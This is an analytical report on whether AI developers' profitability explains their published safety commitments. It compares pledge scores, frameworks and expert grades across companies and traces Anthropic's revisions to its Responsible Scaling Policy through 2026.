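Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left this motive out of their analysis of the companies' incentives, partly because the companies might become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grew.

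Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so if DeepMind makes commitments like Anthropic's, the reason could be its founders' values or its capable models, but not a lack of money. To separate the effects of values and capability, a researcher would need a leading developer whose founders had shown little concern about catastrophic risks. Meta in early 2025 is probably the nearest example, although its models were not always among the very best.

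Founders' values should also produce a different pattern over time. A founder who believes in a safety policy has a reason to adopt it before investors ask and to keep it after the company becomes rich. The company's safety commitments should change most clearly when the founders leave or lose control.

#### Whether corporate form adds anything

Some founders tried to write their values into the structure of the company. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss examines the two best-known attempts. OpenAI began its commercial business under the control of a non-profit and limited how much investors and employees could earn. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of society. Anthropic also gave extensive control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are independent of the company's investors.

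Weiss doubts that independent trustees or limits on profits do much to protect the public. Trustees may know less about the technology than the people they oversee, and they may give in to investors if the company would otherwise fail. A limit on profits has little effect on a technology group that invests to get early access to models or to sell computing power. It can also discourage caution, because an investor who can't share in large future gains has less reason to accept a sacrifice now.

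Becoming a public benefit corporation may also change a company less than the name suggests. Directors of ordinary Delaware companies can already put safety ahead of immediate profit if they can plausibly argue that shareholders will benefit in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them.

A company's legal form is therefore a weak explanation for its other safety commitments. The explanation is also partly circular, because choosing an unusual structure and advertising it as a safeguard is itself a visible commitment. The founders' values could explain both the legal form and the other commitments.

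### Investors and the pressure for profit

Some critics of self-regulation argue that the need for investment pushes every leading developer towards maximising profit, whatever its founders wanted. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer must spend enormous sums on computing to keep up with the leaders.
2. Only large technology companies and major investors can provide the money.
3. They will not keep funding a developer that might withhold an expensive model for the public good, because they could fund a less cautious competitor instead.
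4. A developer must therefore behave as if profit came first, or lose its place to one that does.

This argument goes further than the claim that investors may dislike strict promises. If it is right, loss-making developers might publish many promises but would have the least freedom to keep expensive ones.

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are the usual evidence. The non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within days. In Weiss's general account of this kind of influence, whoever controls the money, computing power or expertise that a young company needs can often overrule those with formal control.

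But the episode shows that OpenAI's board could not remove a popular chief executive, and both Microsoft's money and the staff's threat to leave mattered. It does not show what Microsoft would have done if OpenAI had delayed one model for a few months after a failed safety test. An investor might tolerate such a delay to avoid a disaster.

Some critics of the argument reply that safety is often profitable because accidents are expensive, and that a company in a close race might be especially anxious to avoid one. This reply is stronger for accidents that would hurt the company soon and visibly than for rare catastrophes, where most of the harm would fall on other people.

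Another reply is that investors funded OpenAI when it limited their profits, and Anthropic when its directors had a duty to the public. This disproves the strongest version of the argument, in which investors refuse any company that does not put profit first. It is less effective against a weaker version, because if Weiss is right that these structures rarely constrain anyone, investors gave up little by accepting them.

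Some companies can still choose how cautious to be, despite competition. Leading developers are few and hard to replace, and their managers consider their consciences and reputations as well as their shareholders. For example, an investor who dislikes the caution of Anthropic's co-founders can sell shares but can't outvote them. Companies that don't need new money soon have the most freedom.

Promises can be hard to abandon because a company that drops one may look dishonest to its staff and customers, and investors who relied on it might sue. Waddock and Graves suggest that companies may begin by "posturing" and later find that the new practices have become part of how they work. For example, a developer that hires a testing team for appearances will then have employees who want to do the testing. Their presence may slow a retreat from safety, although a determined chief executive can still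 close the team.

The argument is more convincing as a description of pressure than as a law. If it is right, the commitments most likely to delay products will weaken as spending grows, while those that require little of the company will survive. The replies suggest the weakening should be slower where founders control the votes or the company has large reserves.

### Customers and recruits

A developer may publish safety commitments because they help it sell. Cautious customers, such as banks, might pay more for a model from a developer known for being careful. Their approval is a form of legitimacy, but profitable developers want it as much as unprofitable ones do.

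Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, writes that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers, engineers, safety researchers and investors. The same message may put off the general public by reminding them of the danger. Airlines largely stopped mentioning safety in their advertising for this reason. The article offers no sales figures, so it is better evidence of how people in business think about safety than of what customers pay for.

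If Gioino is right, developers that sell mainly to companies should talk more about catastrophic risks than those that serve the public. This difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of profits. Meta, for example, makes large profits by advertising to people who use its free services, so it has less reason to reassure corporate buyers. The best test would compare developers with similar customers but different profits.

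Safety commitments can also help with hiring. Delaney and colleagues expect that a reputation for safe development makes it easier to attract customers and talented staff. Employees are harder to fool than most outsiders because they can see whether the company runs the tests it has promised. A developer that wants to hire worried researchers should therefore offer them something they can check from inside, such as computing power for safety research or protection for whistleblowers.

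The kinds of safety research that companies publish give some support to the commercial explanation. Delaney and colleagues classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways to train models on human preferences. This work can make a chatbot safer, but it also makes the chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend customers. The companies published nothing on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, and Delaney and colleagues saw little incentive for them to do more in that area.

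Published papers are an incomplete record, because a company might keep its most commercially valuable safety work secret. The sample includes only two loss-making developers and one owned by a profitable group, which is too few to show whether profits made a difference.

If customers reward safety, the order of events should also be different, with commitments coming before profits. Hang and colleagues found this order for environmental performance. Improvements were followed by better financial results after two years (a correlation of 0.11) and three years (0.16), but by hardly any improvement in results after one. A young developer could therefore make strong commitments while losing money, and later become profitable partly because of those commitments. Comparing companies in a single year would miss this.

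### Preparing for the law, or shaping it

A developer that expects a law may write a safety framework early to make later compliance easier. It would hire people to test its models and would learn which promises it can keep before breaking them becomes illegal. Pham found that regulatory pressure was among the significant influences on corporate disclosure in emerging markets, although the studies behind this finding were not about AI.

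A developer may instead publish a framework to influence the law. Legislators who need a starting point can borrow from it, and may then overlook rules that no company has proposed. They might also conclude from it that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Companies have an interest in suggesting rules that suit their own methods or would be hard for smaller competitors to follow.

A company that was only preparing for regulation would write a framework close to the strictest law it thought likely. One that hoped to shape the law would promise what it could comfortably do and then lobby against bills that went further. To tell these motives apart, a researcher would have to compare each framework with the bills under discussion at the time and with what the company told legislators.

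If regulation drives commitments, they should cluster before votes and deadlines, and new voluntary ones should become less common once the law is settled. Profits should matter little among companies that face the same law. If anything, profitable firms should make more commitments, because a large and profitable group has more sales to protect and more lawyers to draft its policies.

### The predictions compared

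Several of these explanations predict that profits have no effect among developers that are alike in some other way, such as capability or type of customer. A simple comparison showing that loss-making developers promised more would be consistent with legitimacy-seeking, but also with most of the other explanations. Differences over time, and between commitments that are merely visible and those that are burdensome to keep, are therefore more useful for telling the explanations apart.

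| Explanation | Effect of higher profits on commitments | Change over time | Visible or costly commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Negative | More before raising money, fewer once reserves are large | Mainly visible |
| Slack resources | Positive | More soon after good results | Mainly costly |
| Costly signals | None among equally careful firms | Fewer once a firm has a long record | Costly, with a penalty for breaking them |
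| Size and exposure | None among equally exposed firms | More after growth or bad publicity | Mainly visible |
| Closeness to dangerous capabilities | None among equally capable firms | More detail as models approach thresholds | Visible, with strictness uncertain |
| Founders' values | None among firms with similar founders | Early and steady until the founders leave | Both |
| Customers and recruits | None at first, but commitments raise later profits | More before sales or hiring grow | Those that buyers or staff can check |
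| Expected regulation | None or slightly positive | More before a law, few new ones after it | Visible and close to the likely law |
| Investors' pressure for profit | Positive for costly commitments, if profits give a firm more freedom | Costly ones weaken as spending grows | Mainly visible |

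## Comparing companies by profit and by commitment

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares AI developers' profits with their safety commitments. Researchers have studied which companies publish principles for responsible AI and which discuss AI in their annual reports, but few measured profit. Anyone can group companies by profit and compare their published safety scores, but so few companies have scores that leaving one out can reverse the result.

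### The nearest studies

The closest large study is Ahmed and Jia's *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (2024). They listed 8,734 companies that held AI patents or had advertised at least five AI jobs in 2019, and research assistants searched the web for each company's responsible AI principles. Only 125 (1.4%) had published any in English.

Companies that advertised more jobs for AI scientists with doctorates were more likely to have published principles. The odds rose by 22% with each one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale, which probably means about 2.7 times as many advertisements. Ahmed and Jia argue that AI scientists tend to favour responsible development and are scarce enough to influence their employers.

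This supports part of the reasoning behind the claim about profits, because staff are one of the groups whose approval a developer may need. But it doesn't link that need to losses. One of Ahmed and Jia's examples is Google, which was highly profitable but still gave way to its staff in October 2018, when it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract after employees protested about an earlier one. The study controlled for companies' size, revenue and research spending, but not for profit.

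A smaller study covers startups, which are more likely to be losing money. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed 225 of them in early 2021 and found that 58% had ethical principles for AI. Startups that had raised money by the end of 2019 were no more or less likely to have principles than the others. Earlier funding also had little connection with whether a startup had given something up to follow its principles, for example by turning away a customer.

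The study's results on institutional investors are contradictory. According to the abstract, startups with these investors were more likely to have principles, but in the regression table they were 25 percentage points less likely. The model in that table also explained almost none of the variation between startups, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect. Only 6% of the startups contacted replied, and the survey did not cover profits, so the study is weak evidence either way.

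Some studies of listed companies include profit, but they measure how much a company says about AI, not what it promises about safety. *AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations* covers 300 of the world's largest companies from 2020 to 2024 and reports no material association between how often they discussed AI and short-term changes in their profitability. Lui studied 32 Malaysian commercial banks from 2019 to 2023 and found that those disclosing more about AI had higher returns on assets and equity.

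Other studies of this kind point to the nature of the business. Research on American annual reports, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), found that companies with more AI-skilled employees were more likely to discuss AI, and that size, valuation and age also mattered. *Firm-Level AI Ethical Awareness* measured how much awareness of AI ethics companies showed in calls with investors. The main predictors were a company's wider engagement with social responsibility and whether it had a chief information officer.

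None of these studies found that less profitable companies say more about AI. But a bank describing its chatbot in an annual report is very different from a developer promising to withhold a dangerous model.

### The White House signatories regrouped by profit

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges covers 16 signatories, enough for a rough comparison. The study did not group the companies by profit, so the group averages below were calculated for this report from its published scores, and no reviewer has checked them.

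| Taken as loss-making | Score | Taken as profitable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Google | 77% |
| Anthropic | 80% | Microsoft | 73% |
| Cohere | 43% | Amazon | 67% |
| Scale AI | 40% | Meta | 67% |
| Inflection | 37% | IBM | 53% |
| Stability AI | 37% | Nvidia | 50% |
| | | Salesforce | 50% |
| | | Palantir | 47% |
| | | Adobe | 37% |
| | | Apple | 13% |
| **Average** | **53.3%** | **Average** | **53.3%** |

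The loss-making and profitable companies have exactly the same average score, 16 points out of 30, or about 53%. Their medians differ, at 42% for the loss-making companies and 52% for the profitable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic raise the loss-making group's average, since its other members all scored below 45%.

The classification is partly an assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic certainly made losses in 2024, the last year the scores cover, and the ten companies on the right are listed businesses that made operating profits. Cohere, Scale AI, Inflection and Stability AI are private and do not publish full accounts. They are in the loss-making group because young AI companies usually lose money.

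The scores for Palantir and Scale AI are uncertain. The table above uses Wang and colleagues' indicator-by-indicator results, but the text of their paper lists both companies at 37%. Most of the difference comes from Palantir's three points for protecting model weights, which appear in the detailed results but not in the text. Using the lower scores barely changes the comparison.

#### Different strengths

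The equal averages hide some differences between the groups.

| Pledge | Loss-making | Profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking their own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 50% | 27% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 42% | 30% |
| Sharing information about risks | 58% | 50% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 96% | 90% |
| Reporting publicly on their systems | 64% | 64% |
| Protecting model weights | 22% | 23% |
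| Research on societal risks | 46% | 60% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 17% | 47% |

The loss-making companies' lead on red-teaming comes entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which got full marks. The other four loss-making companies averaged 25%, about the same as the profitable group.

The profitable companies' largest lead is on the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, where a rich company can easily pay for programmes that earn points. This fits the slack-resources explanation. However, it also predicts that profitable companies will do better at protecting model weights, and they did not. Without Palantir's disputed points, their average there falls from 23% to 13%.

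#### Sensitivity to single companies

Small changes to the list can favour either group.

| Change | Loss-making | Profitable |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Leave out OpenAI | 47.3% | 53.3% |
| Leave out Stability AI | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Leave out Apple | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Use the lower scores for Palantir and Scale AI | 52.8% | 52.3% |
| Classify companies by their net result for 2022 | 54.2% | 52.5% |
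| Give each of the eight pledges equal weight | 49.3% | 49.0% |

Classifying companies by their 2022 net results moves Amazon and Palantir into the loss-making group. Both reported net losses in that year, the last full year before they signed, although Amazon made an operating profit.

Some of these changes are justifiable. Apple had only five months to publish anything before the scoring ended, so a researcher could reasonably exclude it, which would put the profitable companies 4.5 points ahead. Another could keep Apple and leave out Stability AI because it mainly makes image models, which would put the loss-making companies 3.4 points ahead.

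With only 16 companies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores is wide, running from a lead of about 24 percentage points for loss-making companies to a lead of about 24 points for profitable ones. The equal averages are therefore poor evidence that profit has no effect, since an effect of 10 or even 20 points in either direction would be consistent with these scores.

### Leading developers and the rest

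A company's score is far more closely related to its position in AI development than to its profit. The six highest scorers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all members of the Frontier Model Forum.

| | Loss-making | Profitable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading developers | 81.7% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Other ten signatories | 39.2% | 41.7% | 40.7% |

Being one of the six companies accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores, while profit accounts for none. Wang and colleagues gave most of the points on one indicator, sharing information about risks, for belonging to the forum. But that indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so it can account for only a small part of the 34-point gap.

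Of these scores, the top row best supports the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two loss-making companies among the leaders, rank first and second. Six companies form 15 possible pairs, so chance alone would put these two in the top places one time in 15, or about 7%.

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic scored only one point more than Google, so the two would have tied if the scorers had given Anthropic one point fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic are also related cases, since several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If the pair counts as one case among five, it would rank first by chance one time in five.

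The result also depends on which companies count as leading developers. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments were these six and Inflection. Including Inflection lowers the loss-making companies' average to 66.7%, below the profitable companies' 70.8%.

### The Seoul signatories

The Seoul commitments allow a different comparison, because every signatory promised to publish a safety framework but only some did so. Of the 20 signatories, eight are large companies or groups with profitable businesses: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and Samsung. Ten were standalone developers, nearly all of which probably lose money. The other two, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are in the United Arab Emirates and do not publish their finances.

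By December 2025, METR had counted published frameworks from six of the eight profitable companies, and IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. Of the ten standalone developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Magic and xAI had published frameworks, while 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral and Zhipu had not, according to Stelling and colleagues.

If IBM and Samsung count, all eight profitable companies published something, compared with five of the ten standalone ones. By chance alone, all five non-publishers would fall in the standalone group about 3% of the time. This result goes against the claim and looks stronger than the two loss-making companies' lead in the White House scores.

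The difference also depends on how a few companies are treated. If IBM's and Samsung's documents don't count as frameworks, six of the eight profitable companies published one, compared with five of the ten standalone developers. Chance would produce a lead at least that large 28% of the time. Three of the five developers that published nothing are Chinese companies, which operate under different rules and expectations. Excluding them leaves five of seven standalone developers with a framework. With IBM's and Samsung's documents counted again, this exclusion raises the probability of the profitable companies' lead arising by chance from 3% to 20%.

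Among the companies that published a framework, profit makes little difference to how many of METR's nine elements it contains. The five standalone developers average 7.0 elements, and the six profitable companies average 7.5. G42, which has all nine, is in neither group, and adding it to either would leave the profitable companies ahead.

SaferAI scored the text of the same frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places and Cohere came last, and all three lose money. If profit made no difference to the scores, two of the five standalone developers would take the top two places about 15% of the time.

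The ranking can also change from one criterion to the next. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they have a senior executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic received 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft received 25% each. The other eight, including OpenAI, described no such role. Anthropic is loss-making, but the three companies tied for second include both profitable and loss-making companies.

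### The expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades cover fewer companies but a wider range of performance. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, counted here as parts of profitable groups, average 1.40 points out of 4.3, while the other six companies, counted as loss-making, average 1.21.

Loss-making companies took the top two places and the bottom three, so knowing that a company loses money hardly helps predict its grade.

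Several of the classifications are doubtful, and changing them matters more here than it did for the White House pledges.

| Treatment | Loss-making | Profitable |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| Leave out DeepSeek and Z.ai | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| Leave out Mistral | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Count xAI as part of a profitable SpaceX | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Count Anthropic as profitable | 0.92 | 1.72 |

Leaving out DeepSeek and Z.ai because of doubts about their finances would put the loss-making companies ahead. Moving xAI to the profitable group would have the same effect, and there is a case for doing so, since Google DeepMind is already in that group because of its parent's profits.

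Moving Anthropic between the two groups changes the result most. Anthropic made an operating profit in the quarter when the institute finished collecting its evidence, so by the latest quarterly figures, profitable companies scored almost twice as high as loss-making ones. With the annual result, which is the better guide, the profitable group's lead shrinks to 0.19.

The comparison also depends on the edition of the ranking. In the December 2025 edition, loss-making xAI ranked fourth and profitable Meta sixth, but by July 2026 xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth, as Axios reported.

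#### Visible and less visible safety

The grades also allow a rough test of motives. If Anthropic and OpenAI were mainly seeking approval, their lead over Google DeepMind and Meta should be larger for information sharing than for current harms. The averages below come from converting the institute's letter grades into points.

| Domain | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind and Meta | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
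| Information sharing | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Current harms | 2.35 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Existential safety | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.50 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 1.80 | 0.50 |

The gaps for information sharing and current harms are the same size, so the prediction fails on these grades. The letter grades round scores down, which could change each gap by a few tenths of a point, but probably not enough to make the two gaps very different.

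Meta accounts for much of the gap in every domain. Anthropic and OpenAI lead Google DeepMind by 0.8 points in governance and by half a point or less in the other domains, except risk assessment, where all three companies have the same grade. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising the company publicly. These practices may be unrelated to Meta's profitability.

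Taken together, the comparisons do not show that loss-making developers promise more than profitable ones. Anthropic and OpenAI do better than their profitable rivals on most measures, but the pattern disappears or reverses when other loss-making companies are included.

### Why a few companies can't settle the question

The main problem is the small number of companies, and more scores for the same companies would not solve it. Scores for the White House pledges vary so much that a study would need about 60 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and the world has fewer than 120 developers of advanced models. With six companies in one group and ten in the other, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more.

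Anthropic and OpenAI lead Google and Meta on three of the scores, but all three cover the same four companies and are based partly on the same documents. Together, the scores make it more certain that Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than Meta, but they don't help explain why.

#### Selection

Each set of scores covers only some developers, and the reasons for including them could affect the result. Wang and colleagues did not score loss-making developers that refused to sign the White House pledges or that the White House never approached, so these companies can't lower the average for loss-making developers.

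SaferAI scored only published frameworks, so Mistral and Zhipu don't affect its results, but the Future of Life Institute gave both companies poor grades. Giving a zero to every signatory that published nothing would make the loss-making group look much worse. On METR's elements, for example, the standalone developers' average would fall from 7.0 to 3.5, while the profitable companies' average would fall from 7.5 to 5.6, even if IBM and Samsung also got zero.

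Whether to include companies that have no published framework depends on the question. A researcher testing whether loss-making companies write stricter frameworks should compare only companies that have one. The claim that loss-making companies promise more is about how much a company publishes, so the comparison should include companies that published nothing.

#### Shared causes

Anthropic's and OpenAI's high scores could also come from their capable models, their founders' beliefs or their type of customer, and two companies are too few to determine which matters most.

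Google DeepMind resembles the leading loss-making developers in capability and founders' concerns but belongs to a profitable group. It scores close to them on the White House pledges and somewhat lower with the expert panel. The panel ranked Mistral, a probable loss-maker with less capable models, last. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. These two cases weakly suggest that capability and founders' beliefs matter more than losses, though Mistral also differs from the others in its country, size and customers.

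#### Copying

Statistical tests usually assume that each company decides independently, but AI developers copy one another. Bessen and colleagues found that startups sharing data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely both to have ethical principles and to have turned down business because of them. The researchers think startups often follow standards set by large technology companies, although these companies may also prefer partners that already have principles.

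Companies' principles are also very similar. Ahmed and Jia used software to identify the main topics in the principles of 86 listed companies and found that nearly all covered the same few themes, such as privacy, transparency and fairness. If 20 companies adapt the same document, their texts reflect far fewer than 20 independent decisions.

Copying can also hide a real effect of losses. Suppose a loss-making developer publishes the first safety framework because it needs investors' trust, and its profitable competitors then publish similar ones to avoid looking careless. A year later, both groups would get similar scores, and only the publication dates would show that losses had an effect.

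### What a better study would need

A proper test would follow many companies over several years, so that researchers could compare each company with itself as well as with others. A simple version of the model would be:

commitments = company effect + year effect + β × earlier operating margin + γ × capability + error

The company effect controls for anything about a company that stays the same, such as its founders or country. The year effect controls for events that affect every company, such as the Seoul summit. If β is negative, a company makes more commitments after its margin falls, as expected if the claim is true. Researchers should estimate the model separately for visible commitments and strict ones, and repeat it with free cash flow and cash reserves in place of the operating margin.

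The model needs at least the following data for each company and year:

- the publication date and full text of every commitment, including later changes;
- audited operating results, cash flow and reserves;
- the capability of its best model compared with the most capable available;
- its age, size, main customers and amount of press coverage;
- the laws that applied to it or that legislators were about to pass;
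- developers that made no commitments, as well as those that did.

Financial data are the hardest to get. Listed companies publish accounts, but most of the developers relevant to this claim were private when they wrote their first frameworks.

Researchers could start with existing data on a wider group of companies. Ahmed and Jia already matched their sample to Compustat, a database of company accounts that includes operating profit. Adding profit to their model would be a small step and would show whether less profitable listed companies are more likely to publish AI principles, though it would reveal little about private developers.

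The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers how almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors use and govern AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ethical AI CIC Data set as of 20 09 2024* (2024) records whether each technology company it covers meets seven criteria for AI principles and oversight, such as having a committee that oversees ethical AI. Alphabet met six of the seven and Amazon met only one, though both are very profitable. Because profitable companies can differ this much, a study would need many companies to detect an effect of profit.

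Company reports and investor calls cover longer periods. Xiong (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, measured how much managers of S&P 500 companies, whose profits are public, discussed responsible AI in 2,452 earnings calls from 2011 to 2021. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used language models to classify AI disclosures in 9,821 British annual reports. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained substantive disclosure of AI risks, and most of the growth in AI risk disclosure came from statements without specific controls or targets. Counting every mention of risk would therefore mostly measure generic wording.

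Even a large dataset would leave it uncertain whether profitability affects commitments, because commitments can also affect profits by attracting customers or delaying products. An outside shock would help, such as investors' increased caution about all technology companies in 2022. This kind of shock puts more pressure on firms that rely on new funding than on profitable ones, for reasons unrelated to their safety policies. If loss-making companies then published more AI principles than before, and profitable companies did not, that would be much better evidence for the claim than any ranking from a single year. Ahmed and Jia's records cover 2018 to 2022, so they would capture only the start of such a response.

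## Whether commitments hold when they cost money

Following one company over several years can show some things that comparing companies can't, because its founders, country and customers mostly stay the same while its finances change. Anthropic is the most useful example. For most of 2025 it spent about three dollars for every dollar it earned, but by mid-2026, with the same people in charge, its revenue roughly covered its operating costs.

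When keeping a safety commitment would delay a product or lose sales, the developer can accept the cost, rewrite the commitment or ignore it. Ignoring a commitment that is still in force is called decoupling. The policy stays on the company's website, but the company works as before. Rewriting is more open, but it can also let the company avoid a cost it had promised to bear.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

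Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorting models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

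The policy caused Anthropic a minor setback in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg reporting, the safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the team had feared.

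The delay was only a week, but Anthropic accepted it when it was losing money and needed investors. If Amodei had mainly wanted to impress investors, he would probably have announced the delay at the time.

Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy in those years. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including early-warning tests, before it trained an ASL-3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had published only broad thresholds for ASL-4 and no such tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

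### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic removed the promise to pause from the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

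The two lists differ most for the most dangerous models. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get much help from it by bypassing its safeguards or stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It promises to meet the stricter standards only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

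The rewrite also added commitments. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on its models, aims to have independent experts review the reports, and publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The policy became more visible but less strict, and a researcher who counted documents would conclude that Anthropic had increased its commitments.

#### Anthropic's reasons

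Anthropic's official argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). His case has four main parts:

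- Cost. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models against attackers backed by governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.
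- Uncertain danger. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in such a situation might persuade nobody else to stop.
- Distorted judgement. If finding a dangerous capability would trigger a ruinous delay, the people running the tests have a reason not to find one.
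- Misdirected effort. Staff worked on what the policy required, such as preventing theft of model weights, and may have neglected ordinary security.

Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He argues that expensive rules with small benefits encourage staff to follow the letter of a policy rather than its purpose, and turn people against safety work in general.

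Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something very like the policy. This is an insider's judgement, but it suggests that the policy changed how Anthropic worked, not only how it looked to outsiders.

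#### The critics' reply

Karnofsky had long treated these policies as early drafts, and in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) he compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and keeps improving. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025 and five between February and July 2026.

Some people had understood Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a binding promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how much Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on its promises. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for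 the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but points out that the policy always allowed for revision.

Revising a promise is more serious if people gave the company something in return for it, as they probably did with Anthropic. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. Someone who turned down another job because of the promise to pause lost part of what Anthropic had offered them, even if the new policy reduces risk more effectively.

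Anthropic withdrew its most expensive commitment after concluding that it might soon have to pay for it. The rewrite was not decoupling, because the company changed the promise publicly, but the company did not bear the cost of keeping the promise either.

### The timing of Anthropic's commitments

The dates can be set beside the company's finances.

| Date | Change in commitment or conduct | Finances |
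|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promises to pause if protections are inadequate | Loss-making |
| October 2024 | Loosens the promise to define the next safety level in advance | Loss-making |
| February 2025 | Delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet for tests | Loss-making and raising money |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause | Operating loss of about $1.7 billion that quarter |
| September 2026 | Promises to admit outside evaluators | Operating loss of $567 million that quarter, with a listing in preparation |
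| November 2026 | Announces a six-week training delay | Raised $81.3 billion eleven days earlier |

If Anthropic made promises because it needed approval, it should have weakened them as it became more secure. It dropped its strictest promise while its losses were shrinking fast relative to its revenue. However, it had not yet had a profitable quarter in 2026, and it was three months away from confidentially filing for a stock listing, a filing it announced on 1 June. A company preparing to raise money from the public had a reason to keep its promises, or at least to delay weakening them.

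The later events are also mixed evidence. Anthropic made the promise about evaluators between the filing and the listing, when approval mattered most, but announced the training delay after it had the money. Six events at one company can fit several theories, and Anthropic's models were becoming more capable throughout, which affects how much its promises cost.

### Four developers weakened the same promise

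The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers argued that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios also notes the institute's own views on AI risk, which are a reason to be more cautious about its grades than about its finding that promises changed. Anthropic's own text confirms that its promises changed.

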